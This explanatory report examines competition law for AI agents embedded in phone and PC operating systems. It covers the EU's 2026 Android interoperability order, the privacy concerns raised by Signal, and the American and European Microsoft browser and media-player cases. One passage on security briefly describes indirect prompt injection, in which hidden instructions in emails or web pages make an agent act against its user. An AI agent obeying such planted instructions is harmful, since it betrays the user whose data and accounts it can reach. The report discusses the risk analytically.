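# Competition Law and AI Agents Built into Operating Systems

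## What an agent in the operating system can do, and which laws bear on it

An operating system (OS) is the software that runs a phone or computer, shares its hardware among apps and controls what each app may do. Almost every phone in Europe runs either Google's Android or Apple's iOS. Google (with Gemini), Apple and Microsoft have begun building AI agents into their operating systems. An OS-embedded agent is an assistant that comes with the operating system, reads context from the user's apps and acts inside those apps on the user's behalf.

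These agents matter to competition law because the company that makes the operating system also decides what rival agents can access. They matter to security engineers because an agent becomes useful by working across apps that the operating system normally keeps separate. Software from the company that controls the operating system is first-party, and all other software is third-party. A rival assistant such as ChatGPT and a private messenger such as Signal are both third-party on an Android phone, but the assistant's developer wants access to other apps, while the messenger's developer wants to keep assistants out.

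### How an operating system keeps apps apart

Phones run each app in a sandbox, an isolated space from which it cannot read another app's data or control another app. Android borrows an older idea from shared computers, where each person had an account and could not open other people's files. It gives every app its own user ID and process, and the kernel, the innermost layer of the system, enforces the separation. The Android Open Source Project's *Application Sandbox* gives the example of an app that tries to read another app's data or dial the phone without permission, and fails because it lacks the privileges. To break out of the sandbox, an attacker generally has to compromise the kernel.

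The iPhone works on the same principle. According to Apple's *Security of runtime process in iOS, iPadOS, and visionOS*, a third-party app can get information other than its own only through services that the system explicitly provides.

Permissions are controlled exceptions to these restrictions. Users can grant some of them, such as access to the microphone. Others are reserved for apps that ship with the system, and users cannot grant them to downloaded apps. The maker of the operating system decides which permissions belong to each group.

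### One request in four steps

The European Commission, the EU body that regulates large platforms, divides an assistant's work into invocation, context, actions and resources. Its *Alphabet specification proceedings* (2026), named after Google's parent company, use the example of a user who asks an assistant to order dinner from a restaurant "as usual". This section describes Android as it stood in mid-2026. On 16 July that year, the Commission ordered Google to open eleven features to rivals, nearly all of them by August 2027.

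**Being summoned.** The user summons Gemini by holding down the power button or saying "Hey Google", as Android Central's *Gemini on the Pixel 10 can now handle tasks* describes. To listen for the phrase all day without draining the battery, the phone uses a low-power chip and a small model trained on that one phrase. The economist Fiona Scott Morton explains in *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (2026) that Google has kept this hardware path closed to third parties. Google has also mapped a long press of the home button to its own tools, which then receive whatever is on the screen. A rival installed as an ordinary app has to be opened from its icon, and it doesn't receive what the user was just looking at.

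**Reading context.** An agent asked to order "as usual" needs the user's past orders and delivery address. An agent in the operating system can read a central store on the phone where apps deposit searchable data, the contents of the screen, and live feeds from the microphone, camera and other sensors. Google lets only the default assistant use the central store, AppSearch, and only one assistant can be the default at a time, so a rival cannot use it alongside Gemini. An ordinary app can read only its own files, what the user types into it and whatever the user's permissions allow. It cannot read the order history in the delivery company's sandbox, so the user has to name the dish.

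**Acting in apps.** There are two ways to place the order. Under structured integration, the delivery app offers chosen actions for an agent to call. Google's *Overview of AppFunctions* sets out the sequence for Android:

1. The developer marks certain functions in the app's code, for example "send message" or "create note".
2. A software library generates a file listing them, and Android indexes it.
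3. The agent looks up the available functions, picks one that fits the request and runs it with the right details filled in.

The agent needs a special permission for this. Android Authority reported that in Android 16 only system apps could hold that permission, which for the assistant role meant the Google app. Developers could also refuse some callers.

Screen automation needs no such preparation. Gemini opens the delivery app in a virtual window, reads what is there, and scrolls, taps and types as a person would. Google's *The Intelligent OS*, which introduced the feature in early 2026, advertises it to developers as agentic reach "with zero code". The agent can try anything a user could do by hand, whereas with structured integration the developer decides what it may do. Google limited the first version to a short list of food, grocery and ride apps in the United States and Korea. Users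 could watch and take over at any point, and Gemini was to alert them before a purchase.

An ordinary app can do neither of these things through the official channels. It can recommend a restaurant, but the user has to place the order. Android does have an older route to such access, an accessibility interface meant for tools such as screen readers, and past abuse of it explains some of the caution. In a filing to the Commission, Apple (2026) points to SharkBot, a banking trojan that for years used this interface to read other apps, intercept security codes and fill in transfer forms.

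**Using the phone's resources.** An agent does some of its work on the phone and some in a data centre. During screen automation, activity in the virtual window is sent to the cloud for processing, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini automation on Pixel 10, S26 can book rides and place orders*. The phone still has to keep the task running while the user does something else. Third-party apps can already call Google's small on-device model, Gemini Nano, but before the July order they had no guarantee of the same performance as Google's own services. A rival that brings its own model has no guarantee of equal access to the processor or equal freedom to run in the background.

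Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal commentary on the July order, treats these steps as a loop in which a gap at any stage makes competition on the merits unrealistic. That seems too strong for some of the gaps. If the wake word is missing, the user only has to tap a few times, but if the action step is missing, an agent asked to order dinner can only make a suggestion. Scott Morton more carefully describes the foreclosure (shutting rivals out from the customers or inputs they need) as substantial but not absolute.

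### What an encrypted messenger can promise

Signal promises that only the sender and the recipient can read a message. It keeps that promise mainly through end-to-end encryption. The sender's phone scrambles the text and only the recipient's phone can unscramble it, so the servers in between can't read it. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2024) calls end-to-end encryption the gold standard for securing communications and says it serves billions of people.

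However, the recipient's phone has to decrypt a message to display it, and from then on encryption no longer protects it. Its privacy depends on the sandbox and on the restraint of whoever makes the operating system. Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, bases her case against OS-embedded agents on this fact. The Next Web's *Signal's Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots 'are not your friends'* summarises her argument that an agent that reads messages before encryption or after decryption makes the encryption irrelevant to privacy. Apple, which has quite different interests, made the same technical point when it told the Commission that encryption cannot protect data from a process that already has the keys or privileged access.

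An app-level security guarantee is a promise that an app's developer makes about users' data. It holds only if the operating system respects the app's boundary. For example, a bank makes such a promise when it assures customers that nobody else can start a transfer from its app.

An app can do little to defend such a guarantee on its own. When Microsoft released Recall, a Windows feature that takes a screenshot every few seconds, it gave developers no fine-grained way to keep their apps out. Signal resorted to a setting meant for copy-protected films, which blacks out its window in any screenshot. In *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall*, a post on Signal's blog, jlund (2025) conceded that this could break screen readers for blind users and said that apps had "essentially no control" over what Recall captured.

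The guarantee always had limits. Signal can block screenshots on a user's own device but, according to its *Screen Security* page, not on the other person's. A recipient could always copy a message and pass it on, but with an agent in the operating system, this can happen without the recipient deciding to do it. Someone who switched the agent on months ago may expose every later conversation, and the people writing to them have no way of knowing.

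This has already happened more with some features than with others. Google says that during screen automation Gemini can reach only limited apps and not the rest of the device, so ordering a pizza this way would not expose a user's Signal messages. Context features can reach more. One of the European Commission's examples is an assistant that shows the user a flight number from an email when the user's partner asks about it in a message, which requires the assistant to read the partner's message. If the partner wrote on Signal and the assistant took the text from the screen, it would have read part of a conversation between two other people.

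The digital-rights group EFF holds that system-level AI should never access encrypted conversations unless the user has opted in. jlund goes further and asks for tools that let an app's developer refuse access. The difference matters because one user's opt-in also exposes the messages of everyone who writes to that user.

### Two harms

Excluding rival agents harms competition. It hurts the companies that make them and leaves users with fewer or worse assistants. The loss of app guarantees harms messaging services, banks and their users, including people who have never used an AI agent. This second harm would exist even if there were only one agent and nobody wanted to compete with it.

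A phone whose maker lets only its own agent read the screen shows both harms. If a regulator orders the maker to give five rival assistants the same access, the exclusion ends, but Signal may well be worse off. When a user switches on all six assistants, six companies' software can read a chat that only one company's could read before, and each company has its own servers and bugs. Suppose the maker instead gives Signal a switch that hides its window from every agent, including the maker's own. Signal can then keep its promise again, but the rivals still lack the access they need to order dinner for the user. If the maker refuses the rivals access on security grounds while its own agent keeps reading the screen, both harms remain.

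Google and Apple both warn that the first of these remedies is dangerous. *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports Google's warning that giving outside apps deep, system-level permissions risks a security catastrophe. Apple argues that weakening the sandboxes that isolate apps would let a single compromised app act across the whole device. Apple has a stake in the matter, since the same European duty binds iOS. But the mechanism it describes is real, and a dangerous permission can go wrong in more ways when more apps hold it.

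The argument also applies to the two companies' own agents, although they don't take it that far. Much of the danger comes from indirect prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in an email or web page make an agent act against its user, and a first-party agent reads the same emails as a third-party one. Apple's filing cites a study in which all 13 leading models tested were susceptible. Whittaker directs her criticism at the makers of operating systems themselves. In remarks that appear in Fortune's *AI agents are an existential threat to secure messaging* (2025), she said that giving an agent access to Signal messages "really nullifies our reason for being."

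Scott Morton disputes the privacy defence. She argues that users are asking for a product that reads their email and checks their bank balance, and that a gatekeeper can set standards for third parties that want access. The July order lets Google require certification for the five most sensitive features. Certification should keep out careless or malicious assistants, which answers much of Apple's objection. It answers less of Signal's objection, which also applies to well-behaved assistants.

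Apple has proposed that rivals send their requests to a trusted agent inside the operating system, which would carry them out without giving the rivals raw data. This would limit how many companies can read the screen. It would also keep the system's own agent in place and let Apple decide what competitors can do.

### Two kinds of law

Antitrust law prohibits broad types of conduct, such as abusing a dominant position, and leaves an authority or a court to decide afterward, on the facts of the case, whether a particular company has engaged in such conduct. A court can therefore hear evidence on whether a security justification is genuine. However, Scott Morton writes that antitrust enforcement can take a decade to produce remedies, and that European and American authorities spent more than a decade on Google's search business, largely without success. She worries that the market for AI services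 could tip toward one company, which would then take nearly all of it, before any such case ended.

Gatekeeper regulation, such as the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) of 2022, sets duties in advance. The DMA applies to gatekeepers, which the European Commission's *Consultation on the proposed measures for interoperability with Google Android* (2026) describes as companies whose large platforms act as gateways between other businesses and their users. The Commission designates gatekeepers for specific services, including Android, iOS and Windows. Article 6(7) requires a gatekeeper to give others free access to the operating-system features that its own services use. Nobody has to prove that a particular refusal damaged competition. The Commission can also spell out what the duty requires in a specification decision, which it must finish within six months. Such a decision carries no fine, as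 the European Commission (2026) noted when it announced the Android order.

The United States has no comparable rules, so the developer of a rival assistant shut out there would depend on an antitrust case. Regulating quickly also has drawbacks. Apple complains that six months is too short to redesign access to a technology whose risks are still changing. The objection has some merit, because a regulator that acts in advance has to settle technical questions before much evidence exists.

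Both kinds of law deal with exclusion directly, but they protect app guarantees less strongly. Article 6(7) of the DMA allows strictly necessary and proportionate measures to protect the integrity of the operating system, the assistant and the features "provided by the gatekeeper". This doesn't include a third-party messenger, and the gatekeeper, not the messenger, has to justify the measure. European data protection and cybersecurity laws still apply alongside the DMA.

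## The American case over Windows and Internet Explorer, 1994 to 2011

American law on software built into an operating system comes mainly from the government's long dispute with Microsoft over Windows. Courts had to decide whether a company with a monopoly in operating systems could add a web browser, Internet Explorer, when rivals also offered browsers, and then stop computer makers from removing it.

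### The 1994 settlement and its clause on integrated products

The dispute began with the MS-DOS operating system and the Windows 3.11 graphical interface, which Microsoft sold separately before 1995. Novell, which sold a competing version of DOS, complained to the European competition authority in 1993 that Microsoft was using its licences to push PC makers to take MS-DOS along with Windows. Under a "per-processor" licence, a PC maker paid Microsoft for every computer it shipped, so a maker that installed Novell's DOS paid twice. American and European officials reached a joint settlement with Microsoft in July 1994. A judge refused to approve the American version in February 1995, partly because it did not address some of Microsoft's practices, but an appeals court overruled him later that year.

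The settlement was a consent decree, a court order to which both sides agree. It banned tying (supplying one product only together with another), so Microsoft could no longer make a Windows licence conditional on the PC maker licensing another product. A proviso said the ban did not prohibit Microsoft "from developing integrated products". *United States of America v. Microsoft Corporation* (1998), a ruling by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, recounts that Microsoft had first claimed a right to develop integrated products "that provide technological benefits to end users". Microsoft later removed those words, objecting to vague criteria, and assured the officials that the change was not substantive.

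### The 1998 ruling on plausible benefits

Internet Explorer first appeared with Windows 95. Microsoft's licences required PC makers to install the whole package and forbade them to remove any part. In 1997 the government asked a court to hold Microsoft in contempt of the decree and fine it $1 million a day. Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson found the clause too ambiguous for contempt, but he temporarily barred Microsoft from forcing the browser on PC makers. The order changed little in practice, because the two sides agreed that Microsoft could comply by letting PC makers hide the browser's icon. The code stayed on the machine, and four lines of programming could bring the browser back.

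The appeals court reversed Jackson's order in June 1998. The majority defined an integrated product as one that combines functions in a way that gives buyers advantages they couldn't get by buying the parts separately and combining them themselves. Putting the MS-DOS and Windows 3.11 disks in one box would fail this test, since any customer could do the same. Windows 95 passed because the same code produced both the operating system and the graphical interface. Merely "bolting" two products together, for example by rigging Windows to crash when someone deleted the browser file, would also fail.

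To justify integration, Microsoft needed only a "plausible claim that it brings some advantage", not proof that it was an improvement overall. The court found several such claims in the record, including that other programs could use the browser's code without opening the browser and that Windows could use it to show previews of files. The majority chose this lenient standard because it doubted that judges could evaluate the design of complex technology.

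Judge Patricia Wald, who dissented on this point, thought the test far too easy to pass. A designer could mix the code of two products until neither worked alone and call the result integration. She would have weighed the benefits to users against the evidence that people wanted the products separately. Under her approach, building a simple calculator into Windows would have needed little justification because hardly anyone would buy one separately, while building in a browser, which had a real market, would have needed substantial benefits. The majority replied that courts had no predictable way to weigh benefits against separate demand. *An Antitrust Rule for Software Integration*, an article on the ruling, later set out to derive the majority's "plausible consumer benefit" rule from first principles of antitrust law.

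In this ruling, the judges interpreted only the decree. They left open whether the same bundling broke the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute. The government had already filed a new case on that question.

### Why a browser threatened an operating system

The United States and a group of states sued Microsoft in May 1998. Judge Jackson heard the case over 76 days and published his findings in 1999. Windows had more than 95 percent of the market for operating systems on Intel-compatible PCs. An "applications barrier to entry" protected that share, because users wanted the system with the most programs and developers wrote programs for the system with the most users. Windows had more than 70,000 programs, while IBM's competing system, OS/2, had about 2,500 at its peak.

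The D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld these findings in *United States of America v. Microsoft Corporation* (2001), the leading American judgment on the subject. The court also explained how a browser could have broken the barrier. Programs rely on routines that the operating system provides, called application programming interfaces (APIs). One Windows API, for example, draws a box on the screen. Each operating system has its own APIs, so moving a program from one system to another takes time and money.

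Netscape's Navigator browser and Sun Microsystems' Java, a programming language with supporting software, ran on several operating systems and offered their own APIs. This made them middleware, software that sits between the operating system and other programs. If developers wrote for Navigator's APIs, their programs would run on any computer with Navigator. Windows would then have to compete with other operating systems on price and quality.

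On this theory, Microsoft only had to keep Navigator from gaining enough users for developers to start writing software for it. It did not need to make money from browsers or even win the whole browser market. Microsoft pursued the two cheapest ways to reach users, which were to have PC makers install the browser before sale and to have internet providers include it with their sign-up software.

Jackson had found that middleware would need several years to become a substitute for Windows, and that the evidence did not show Navigator and Java would already have brought real competition. Microsoft argued that the plaintiffs had therefore not proved that its conduct preserved its monopoly. The appeals court applied a less demanding test. It asked whether excluding such early-stage rivals was reasonably capable of contributing significantly to a monopoly's survival, and whether Navigator and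 Java were rivals of that kind, and it answered yes to both. The judges admitted that their test was "rather edentulous", or toothless, but said that a stricter one would encourage monopolists to act against rivals earlier. That reasoning is persuasive for deciding liability, but it makes choosing a remedy harder, and the judges said that Microsoft's doubts about causation carried more weight at that stage.

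### Which acts were unlawful

The court applied the same steps to each act. The government first had to show that the act harmed competition, not merely a competitor. Microsoft could then offer a justification, such as greater efficiency or a better product. If Microsoft did so, the government had to rebut the justification or show that the harm outweighed the benefit. Evidence of Microsoft's intent mattered only to the extent that it helped predict the act's effects.

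| Conduct | Ruling | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Barring PC makers from removing the browser's icon, changing the first start-up or promoting rival browsers prominently | Unlawful | It closed one of the two cheapest routes to users |
| Barring PC makers from automatically replacing the whole Windows desktop | Lawful | Replacement would drastically alter Microsoft's copyrighted work |
| Leaving the browser out of Windows' tool for removing programs | Unlawful | Microsoft offered no justification |
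| Putting browser code in the same files as operating-system code | Unlawful | Microsoft showed no benefit from doing so |
| Overriding the user's default browser in some situations | Lawful on this record | The government did not rebut Microsoft's technical reasons |
| Giving the browser away and paying internet providers a bounty for each user | Lawful | Attractive prices are a form of competition |
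| Exclusive deals with internet providers | Unlawful | They covered 14 of the top 15 in North America |
| Making developers favour Microsoft's browser or Java software in return for technical help | Unlawful | The deals reached programs with millions of users |
| Promotional deals with websites | Lawful | The government showed no substantial effect on Navigator |
| An exclusive browser deal with Apple, obtained by threatening to cancel Office for the Mac | Unlawful | It restricted Navigator on a second operating system |
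| Building a faster, incompatible version of Java | Lawful | It made programs run faster on Windows |
| Misleading developers into writing Java programs that ran only on Windows | Unlawful | Microsoft had no competitive explanation |
| Threatening Intel to make it stop helping Sun | Unlawful | Microsoft had no competitive explanation |

The rulings on removal and mixed code bear most directly on product design. PC makers that could not remove Internet Explorer could still add Navigator, but many did not, because a second browser meant more testing, less free space on the hard drive and more calls from confused customers. Microsoft denied mixing the code, saying that the same code performed both browsing and system functions. Government experts testified that some files contained separate functions for each, and the appeals court accepted the trial judge's finding that Microsoft had mixed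 the code.

In 1998, the same court had treated the interweaving of Windows and the browser as evidence of genuine integration. In 2001 it asked what users gained from Microsoft's specific design choices, and Microsoft offered only general claims about efficiency. The court also wrote that the 1998 ruling did not fit prevailing antitrust doctrine to the extent that it disclaimed any ability to evaluate high-tech products. The 2001 approach was in practice closer to Wald's view. However, the judgment does not make an inseparable product unlawful in itself, and a company that documents a specific benefit could do better than Microsoft did.

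The government lost other parts of the case. The court rejected the claim that Microsoft had tried to monopolise browsers, because the government had neither defined a browser market nor shown what barriers protected it. It also set aside Jackson's order to split Microsoft into an operating-system company and an applications company. He had refused to hear evidence on disputed facts about the remedy, and he had given secret interviews to journalists during the case. The court sent the case to a different judge.

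### The test for a tie in platform software

American courts condemn some ties almost automatically, under a per se rule. The rule has four elements: the two products are separate, the seller has market power in the first, the seller forces buyers to take the second as well, and the tie affects a substantial volume of commerce. To decide whether there are two products, courts ask whether enough people want to buy them separately. The leading case concerned a hospital that required its surgical patients to use certain anaesthetists. The Supreme Court found two products because patients and surgeons often asked for other anaesthetists by name.

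Jackson had applied this rule to Windows and Internet Explorer. The D.C. Circuit rejected it for software platforms, mainly because the test for separate demand relies on past demand. The first carmaker to build in a starter motor would have seemed to tie two products, because people still bought starters separately. Operating system makers without market power also bundled browsers, which they had no reason to do unless it saved costs or pleased users. Bundling also helped developers, who could count on every machine having the browser's APIs.

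The court therefore called for a "rule of reason", which weighs the effects of the particular tie. Its instructions for a retrial amount to these steps:

1. **Classify the arrangement.** The claimant shows that a company with market power in the platform supplies a separate product with it. Separate demand only places the case under tying law, and it condemns nothing.
2. **Show harm in the market for the tied product.** For Microsoft this meant browsers. The damage to competition between operating systems, which had decided the monopoly claim, was not enough.
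3. **Hear the justification.** The defendant may show benefits to users or developers, including new ones that come from integration.
4. **Weigh the two.** The claimant must show that the harm outweighs the benefit.

The practices of smaller sellers are useful evidence in the last two steps. If they too sell only the bundle, it probably has real advantages. If they charge less for a version without the browser, enough buyers value the choice to outweigh the savings from bundling. The court also asked whether Microsoft charged more for Windows with the browser than it would have charged without it. The trial judge had made conflicting statements on this question.

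The court limited this approach to platform software tied to complementary software functions. An AI agent supplied with an operating system would seem to fall within it, though proving harm in a defined market could be hard while the market for assistants is new. The government dropped the tying claim in September 2001 without proving such harm, so no court ever applied the approach to Windows.

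### Why a monopolist might tie

According to a well-known argument associated with economists at the University of Chicago, a monopolist gains nothing by tying. To see why, suppose a buyer needs one operating system and one browser each year. Microsoft's operating system is worth $100 to the buyer with Microsoft's browser and $120 with a rival's better one. Each browser costs $10 to supply, and an extra copy of the operating system costs nothing. The rival charges $20 for its browser.

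If Microsoft sells the operating system alone, the buyer pays $20 for the rival browser and up to $100 for Windows, so Microsoft earns $100. If Microsoft ties its own browser to Windows, it can charge only $100 for the pair and earns $90 after the cost of its browser. The rival's better browser makes Windows more valuable, and Microsoft can collect part of that value through the price of Windows, but it loses this revenue if it ties.

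The argument rests on the assumption that the monopoly is safe whatever happens to browsers. Michael Whinston, in *Tying, Foreclosure, and Exclusion* (1990), showed that tying can drive out a rival that needs a certain volume of sales to cover its fixed costs. In his main model, buyers want the two products independently. A monopolist committed to the bundle loses a sale of its monopoly product whenever it loses a sale of the other, so it prices aggressively, and the rival may then earn too little to stay in business. The commitment has to be credible, and a tie built into the technology is harder to undo than one in a contract. Whinston also found that the older argument still holds when every buyer needs both products together and the monopoly product has no substitute.

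Dennis Carlton and Michael Waldman added change over time to the analysis of tying in *The Strategic Use of Tying to Preserve and Create Market Power in Evolving Industries* (2002). In their model, a company that sells a complementary product can later threaten the monopoly itself, and tying denies that company the sales or users it needs to become a threat. This is close to the middleware theory in the Microsoft case.

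Adding a second year makes the example match their model. If buyers use the rival browser widely in the first year, developers write for it, other operating systems become usable, and competition cuts the price of Windows to $40 in the second year. Suppose also that adding a second browser to a tied machine costs the PC maker $15 in testing and support. Including the $10 supply cost, adding the rival browser then costs at least $25 but raises the machine's value by only $20, so PC makers leave it out.

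| Microsoft's profit per buyer | Year 1 | Year 2 | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No tie, and the rival browser opens up competition | $100 | $40 | $140 |
| No tie, and the threat comes to nothing | $100 | $100 | $200 |
| Tie | $90 | $90 | $180 |

Tying costs Microsoft $10 in the first year and saves it $50 in the second if the threat was real. It is profitable whenever the chance of that threat succeeding is above one in three, and a smaller chance would be enough if Microsoft had more years to protect. Tying leaves buyers worse off, because in the second year they pay $100 for a pair worth $100, when they could have paid $60 for a pair worth $120 without the tie.

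These models show that tying can protect a monopoly, but not that it usually does. A company could also tie products to achieve the savings that the appeals court described, and an outsider might not be able to tell the difference. This is a good reason to prefer the rule of reason to automatic condemnation, although the rule of reason makes the claimant's case difficult and expensive to prove.

### The 2002 final judgment

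Microsoft and the government filed a revised settlement in November 2001. Nine of the states joined it, while others sought stronger terms, including a restriction on binding Microsoft's middleware to Windows. According to the Department of Justice, the public submitted 32,329 comments. The trial court approved the settlement after changing the terms of its own continuing powers, and an appeals court upheld the approval in 2004.

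The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2002) required Microsoft to let users and PC makers hide Internet Explorer and choose a different default, but not to let them delete its code from Windows. PC makers could install rival middleware, display its icons and launch it automatically where Windows would otherwise have launched a similar Microsoft product. Microsoft could not retaliate against a PC maker that did so, and it had to license Windows to the largest PC makers on uniform terms, with a published list of royalties. It could still open its own browser in some cases, such as when a rival browser lacked a feature that Windows needed for valid technical reasons.

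The judgment also required Microsoft to publish the APIs that its own middleware used to obtain services from Windows. Microsoft had to license its communications protocols, the rules by which Windows PCs exchanged data with its servers, on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Article 6(7) of the DMA now uses the same benchmark as the API requirement, which is what the company's own products use.

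A technical committee of three software experts helped enforce these terms. No one who had worked for Microsoft or a competitor in the previous year could serve on it. The government could inspect Microsoft's source code and interview its staff, but it had to give Microsoft a chance to correct violations of most of the important duties before going to court.

Section III.J set out what Microsoft could keep back on security grounds. It did not have to disclose portions of interfaces or protocols if disclosure would compromise the security of particular installations of anti-piracy, anti-virus, software-licensing, digital-rights, encryption or authentication systems. Keys and authorisation tokens were the obvious examples. For interfaces related to several of these systems, Microsoft could also require a licensee to meet four conditions:

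- it had no history of software piracy or wilful violation of intellectual property rights;
- it had a reasonable business need for the interface, for a planned or existing product;
- it met "reasonable, objective standards" for the authenticity and viability of its business;
- it paid for a third party, approved by Microsoft, to test that its program met Microsoft's specifications.

This is narrower than a general right to refuse access on security grounds. Microsoft could withhold only the sensitive portions, and its standards for a licensee's business had to be objective. But the conditions still gave Microsoft considerable discretion, since it chose the standards and approved the testers. A small developer might also struggle to prove that its business was viable. The conditions were a forerunner of the certification in the 2026 Android order.

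Section III.J also let Microsoft withhold interfaces or attach conditions to them, but it gave other developers no right to object when disclosure put their own users at risk. This mattered less on PCs of the time because ordinary Windows programs could usually read the same user's files anyway, so opening an interface to a rival browser did little to reduce other programs' protection. On a phone with sandboxed apps, a similar order could reduce that protection much more.

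### What the judgment achieved by 2011

The judgment was to last five years, but the court extended it because Microsoft was slow to produce usable documentation of its protocols. It expired in May 2011.

Evans, Nichols and Schmalensee (2005) defended the judgment, concluding that its remedies addressed the violations the appeals court had upheld, and in some respects went further, without the harm to consumers that harsher proposals might have caused. All three had consulted for Microsoft in the case, Schmalensee had testified for the company, and Microsoft supported the research. The Justice Department also viewed the judgment favorably when it expired, saying that markets for browsers and other middleware had become more competitive and that the judgment had helped create conditions in which cloud services and mobile devices could develop as alternatives to Windows.

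In *Microsoft: A Remedial Failure* (2009), the economist Carl Shapiro argued that the judgment did too little to restore the competition that Microsoft's conduct had eliminated, because it did not lower the applications barrier. William Page and Seldon Childers, who studied the protocol programme, argued that it demanded an enormous engineering effort and produced little competition.

The market figures partly support each side. Internet Explorer's share of browser use fell from more than 90% in the early 2000s to around half in 2011, as Firefox and then Google's Chrome grew. But Windows still ran on about 90% of PCs, and Netscape, which had agreed in 1998 to be sold to AOL, had long ceased to be an independent company. Nobody can say with confidence how much the judgment contributed to the revival of browser competition, which also depended on better products, faster connections and Google's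 money. The judgment may have helped by deterring Microsoft from blocking or punishing those who promoted the new browsers.

Firefox spread largely through downloads, which the appeals court had considered much less efficient than installation by a PC maker. Faster internet connections made downloading practical, and a downloaded browser, unlike a downloaded AI assistant on a phone, could do nearly everything the built-in one did.

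## Europe's remedies for Windows: unbundling, a browser menu and shared interfaces, 2004 to 2025

The American settlement let PC makers hide Internet Explorer but left its code in Windows. The European Commission tried other measures from 2004, making Microsoft sell a version of Windows without Windows Media Player, publish the interfaces that rival servers needed, and show European users a menu of browsers. In 2009 Microsoft also promised to share the interfaces that its own security products used. Almost fifteen years later, Microsoft blamed that promise for a computer failure that grounded flights around the world.

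### The Media Player decision and the European test for tying

Sun Microsystems complained to the Commission in 1998 that Microsoft was withholding information that Sun's server software needed to work with Windows PCs. In February 2000 the Commission opened its own inquiry, which also covered the media player built into Windows (European Commission, 2004). A media player plays audio and video from files or internet streams. The main rivals to Microsoft's were RealNetworks' RealPlayer and Apple's QuickTime.

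On 24 March 2004 the Commission found that Microsoft had abused its dominant position, both by refusing Sun the information and by tying the player to Windows, and fined it €497 million. The official summary, the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 May 2004* (2007), gives the wrong month in its title but sets out the four elements of an unlawful tie:

1. **Dominance.** The company dominates the market for the tying product. Microsoft accepted that Windows dominated the market for PC operating systems.
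2. **Separate products.** The Commission found that people still wanted media players on their own, that other companies made a business of supplying them, and that Microsoft itself offered its player for other operating systems.
3. **No choice.** Customers could not get Windows without the player. Microsoft objected that the player cost nothing extra and that nobody had to use it. The Commission considered both points irrelevant.
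4. **Foreclosure.** The tie put Microsoft's player on almost every PC in the world. Supporting several formats cost content providers money, so they had reason to choose the format that every PC could play. More content in that format then drew more users to Microsoft's player, although users rated other players more highly.

A company can still defend a tie by showing an objective justification. Microsoft argued that a preinstalled player saved customers time and confusion. The Commission replied that PC makers could install one before sale, so Microsoft did not need to choose it for everybody. It also found that Microsoft had identified no technical benefit that depended on integration.

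Microsoft challenged the decision, and the EU's Court of First Instance (2007) upheld the finding on tying in full. The judges looked at consumer demand to decide whether there were two products, as American courts do. They noted that many people kept acquiring rival players despite the bundle. On foreclosure, they accepted that there was a significant risk that competition would weaken in the near future. Microsoft did not appeal, according to the case note *Case T-201/04, Microsoft v. Commission*.

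This test is easier for an authority to meet than the American rule of reason. The Commission had to show only that the tie was liable to foreclose rivals, not that its harm outweighed its benefits, and Microsoft had to prove any justification. The Commission's reason was that the market might already have tipped by the time there was proof that rivals had lost. That worry is sensible for products with strong network effects, but the test allows an authority to win a case even if the harm it predicted never fully occurs.

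### Windows without the player

Before the decision, Microsoft suggested shipping three rival media players with Windows and letting users pick a default, according to a draft assessment by Gore and van Rooijen (2021), an economic consultant and a competition lawyer, in *Ex Post Assessment of European Competition Policy*. The talks with the Commission failed. On the day of the decision, Microsoft (2004) complained that its offer would have given consumers far more choice than the Commission's order.

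The Commission instead ordered Microsoft to offer PC makers and consumers a fully working version of Windows without the player. Microsoft could keep selling the bundled version, but it could not give a discount to customers who chose it, make the unbundled version perform worse in other respects, or reserve particular Windows APIs for its own player.

The order gave Microsoft 90 days, but the company took more than a year. It first fought the order and then proposed the name "Windows XP Reduced Media Edition", as Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows XP N Not Catching On in Europe* (2005) reported. Microsoft released the product in June 2005 as Windows XP N, at the same price as Windows with the player.

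Hardly anyone bought Windows XP N. Retailers and distributors in Europe took 1,787 copies in nine months, while Microsoft sold 35.5 million copies of ordinary Windows XP there, according to Microsoft figures cited by Gore and van Rooijen. That is about one copy in 20,000. The French chain FNAC ordered nearly half of the 1,787 and said that its customers didn't want the product. No PC maker installed it. Dell told eWeek that most customers expected a new PC to include a media player (*European Vendors Ignore Windows XP N*). Microsoft's managing director in Britain said he would be "very surprised if we've sold any", according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows XP N Stands for No Sales* (2005).

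The price explains most of this. If both versions cost €80, a PC maker that wanted to offer RealPlayer could buy ordinary Windows, add RealPlayer, and sell a machine with two players. Windows XP N would give it only one player for the same €80, and customers might complain if their programs or websites relied on the missing files. In August 2005, Microsoft released a free download that restored those files and its player (Directions on Microsoft, 2005). If Windows XP N had cost €75, a company making a million PCs could have saved €5 million by choosing it, and rival players could have competed for a place on those PCs.

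The Commission could have ordered such a price difference, but it would then have had to decide what a media player was worth when an extra copy cost almost nothing to supply. Gore and van Rooijen think regulators are right to avoid that task. They trace the failure to the legal theory. The Commission had condemned Microsoft for giving customers no choice, so restoring the choice was enough to correct that, even if nobody had a reason to use it. But the decision had also found that rivals suffered because the player was everywhere, and it remained everywhere because ordinary Windows stayed on sale at the same price.

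Microsoft's player nevertheless lost market share. Its share of streaming-player users rose from 45% in January 2004 to 48% a year later, then fell to 37% by January 2009, while Apple's iTunes went from 1% to 20%. PC makers in Europe installed an average of 1.4 rival players per machine in 2004 and 3.2 in 2006. Gore and van Rooijen suggest that the tie may therefore have been less of an obstacle than the Commission thought. Their point is fair, but iTunes had an advantage few rivals could match, because owners of Apple's popular iPod used iTunes to load their music. A company that sold only media player software had no comparable way to overcome the tie. Microsoft's *Implementation of European Commission decision* still lists a Windows N for European customers.

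### The dispute over server interfaces

The other half of the 2004 decision concerned the servers that offices use to share files and printers and to manage user accounts. Microsoft's servers and Windows PCs communicated through protocols, including those used by Active Directory, its system for managing the accounts on a network. Microsoft had given competitors information about the protocols in earlier versions of its products. After it stopped, Sun could not build a server that worked as well in a Windows network as Microsoft's own.

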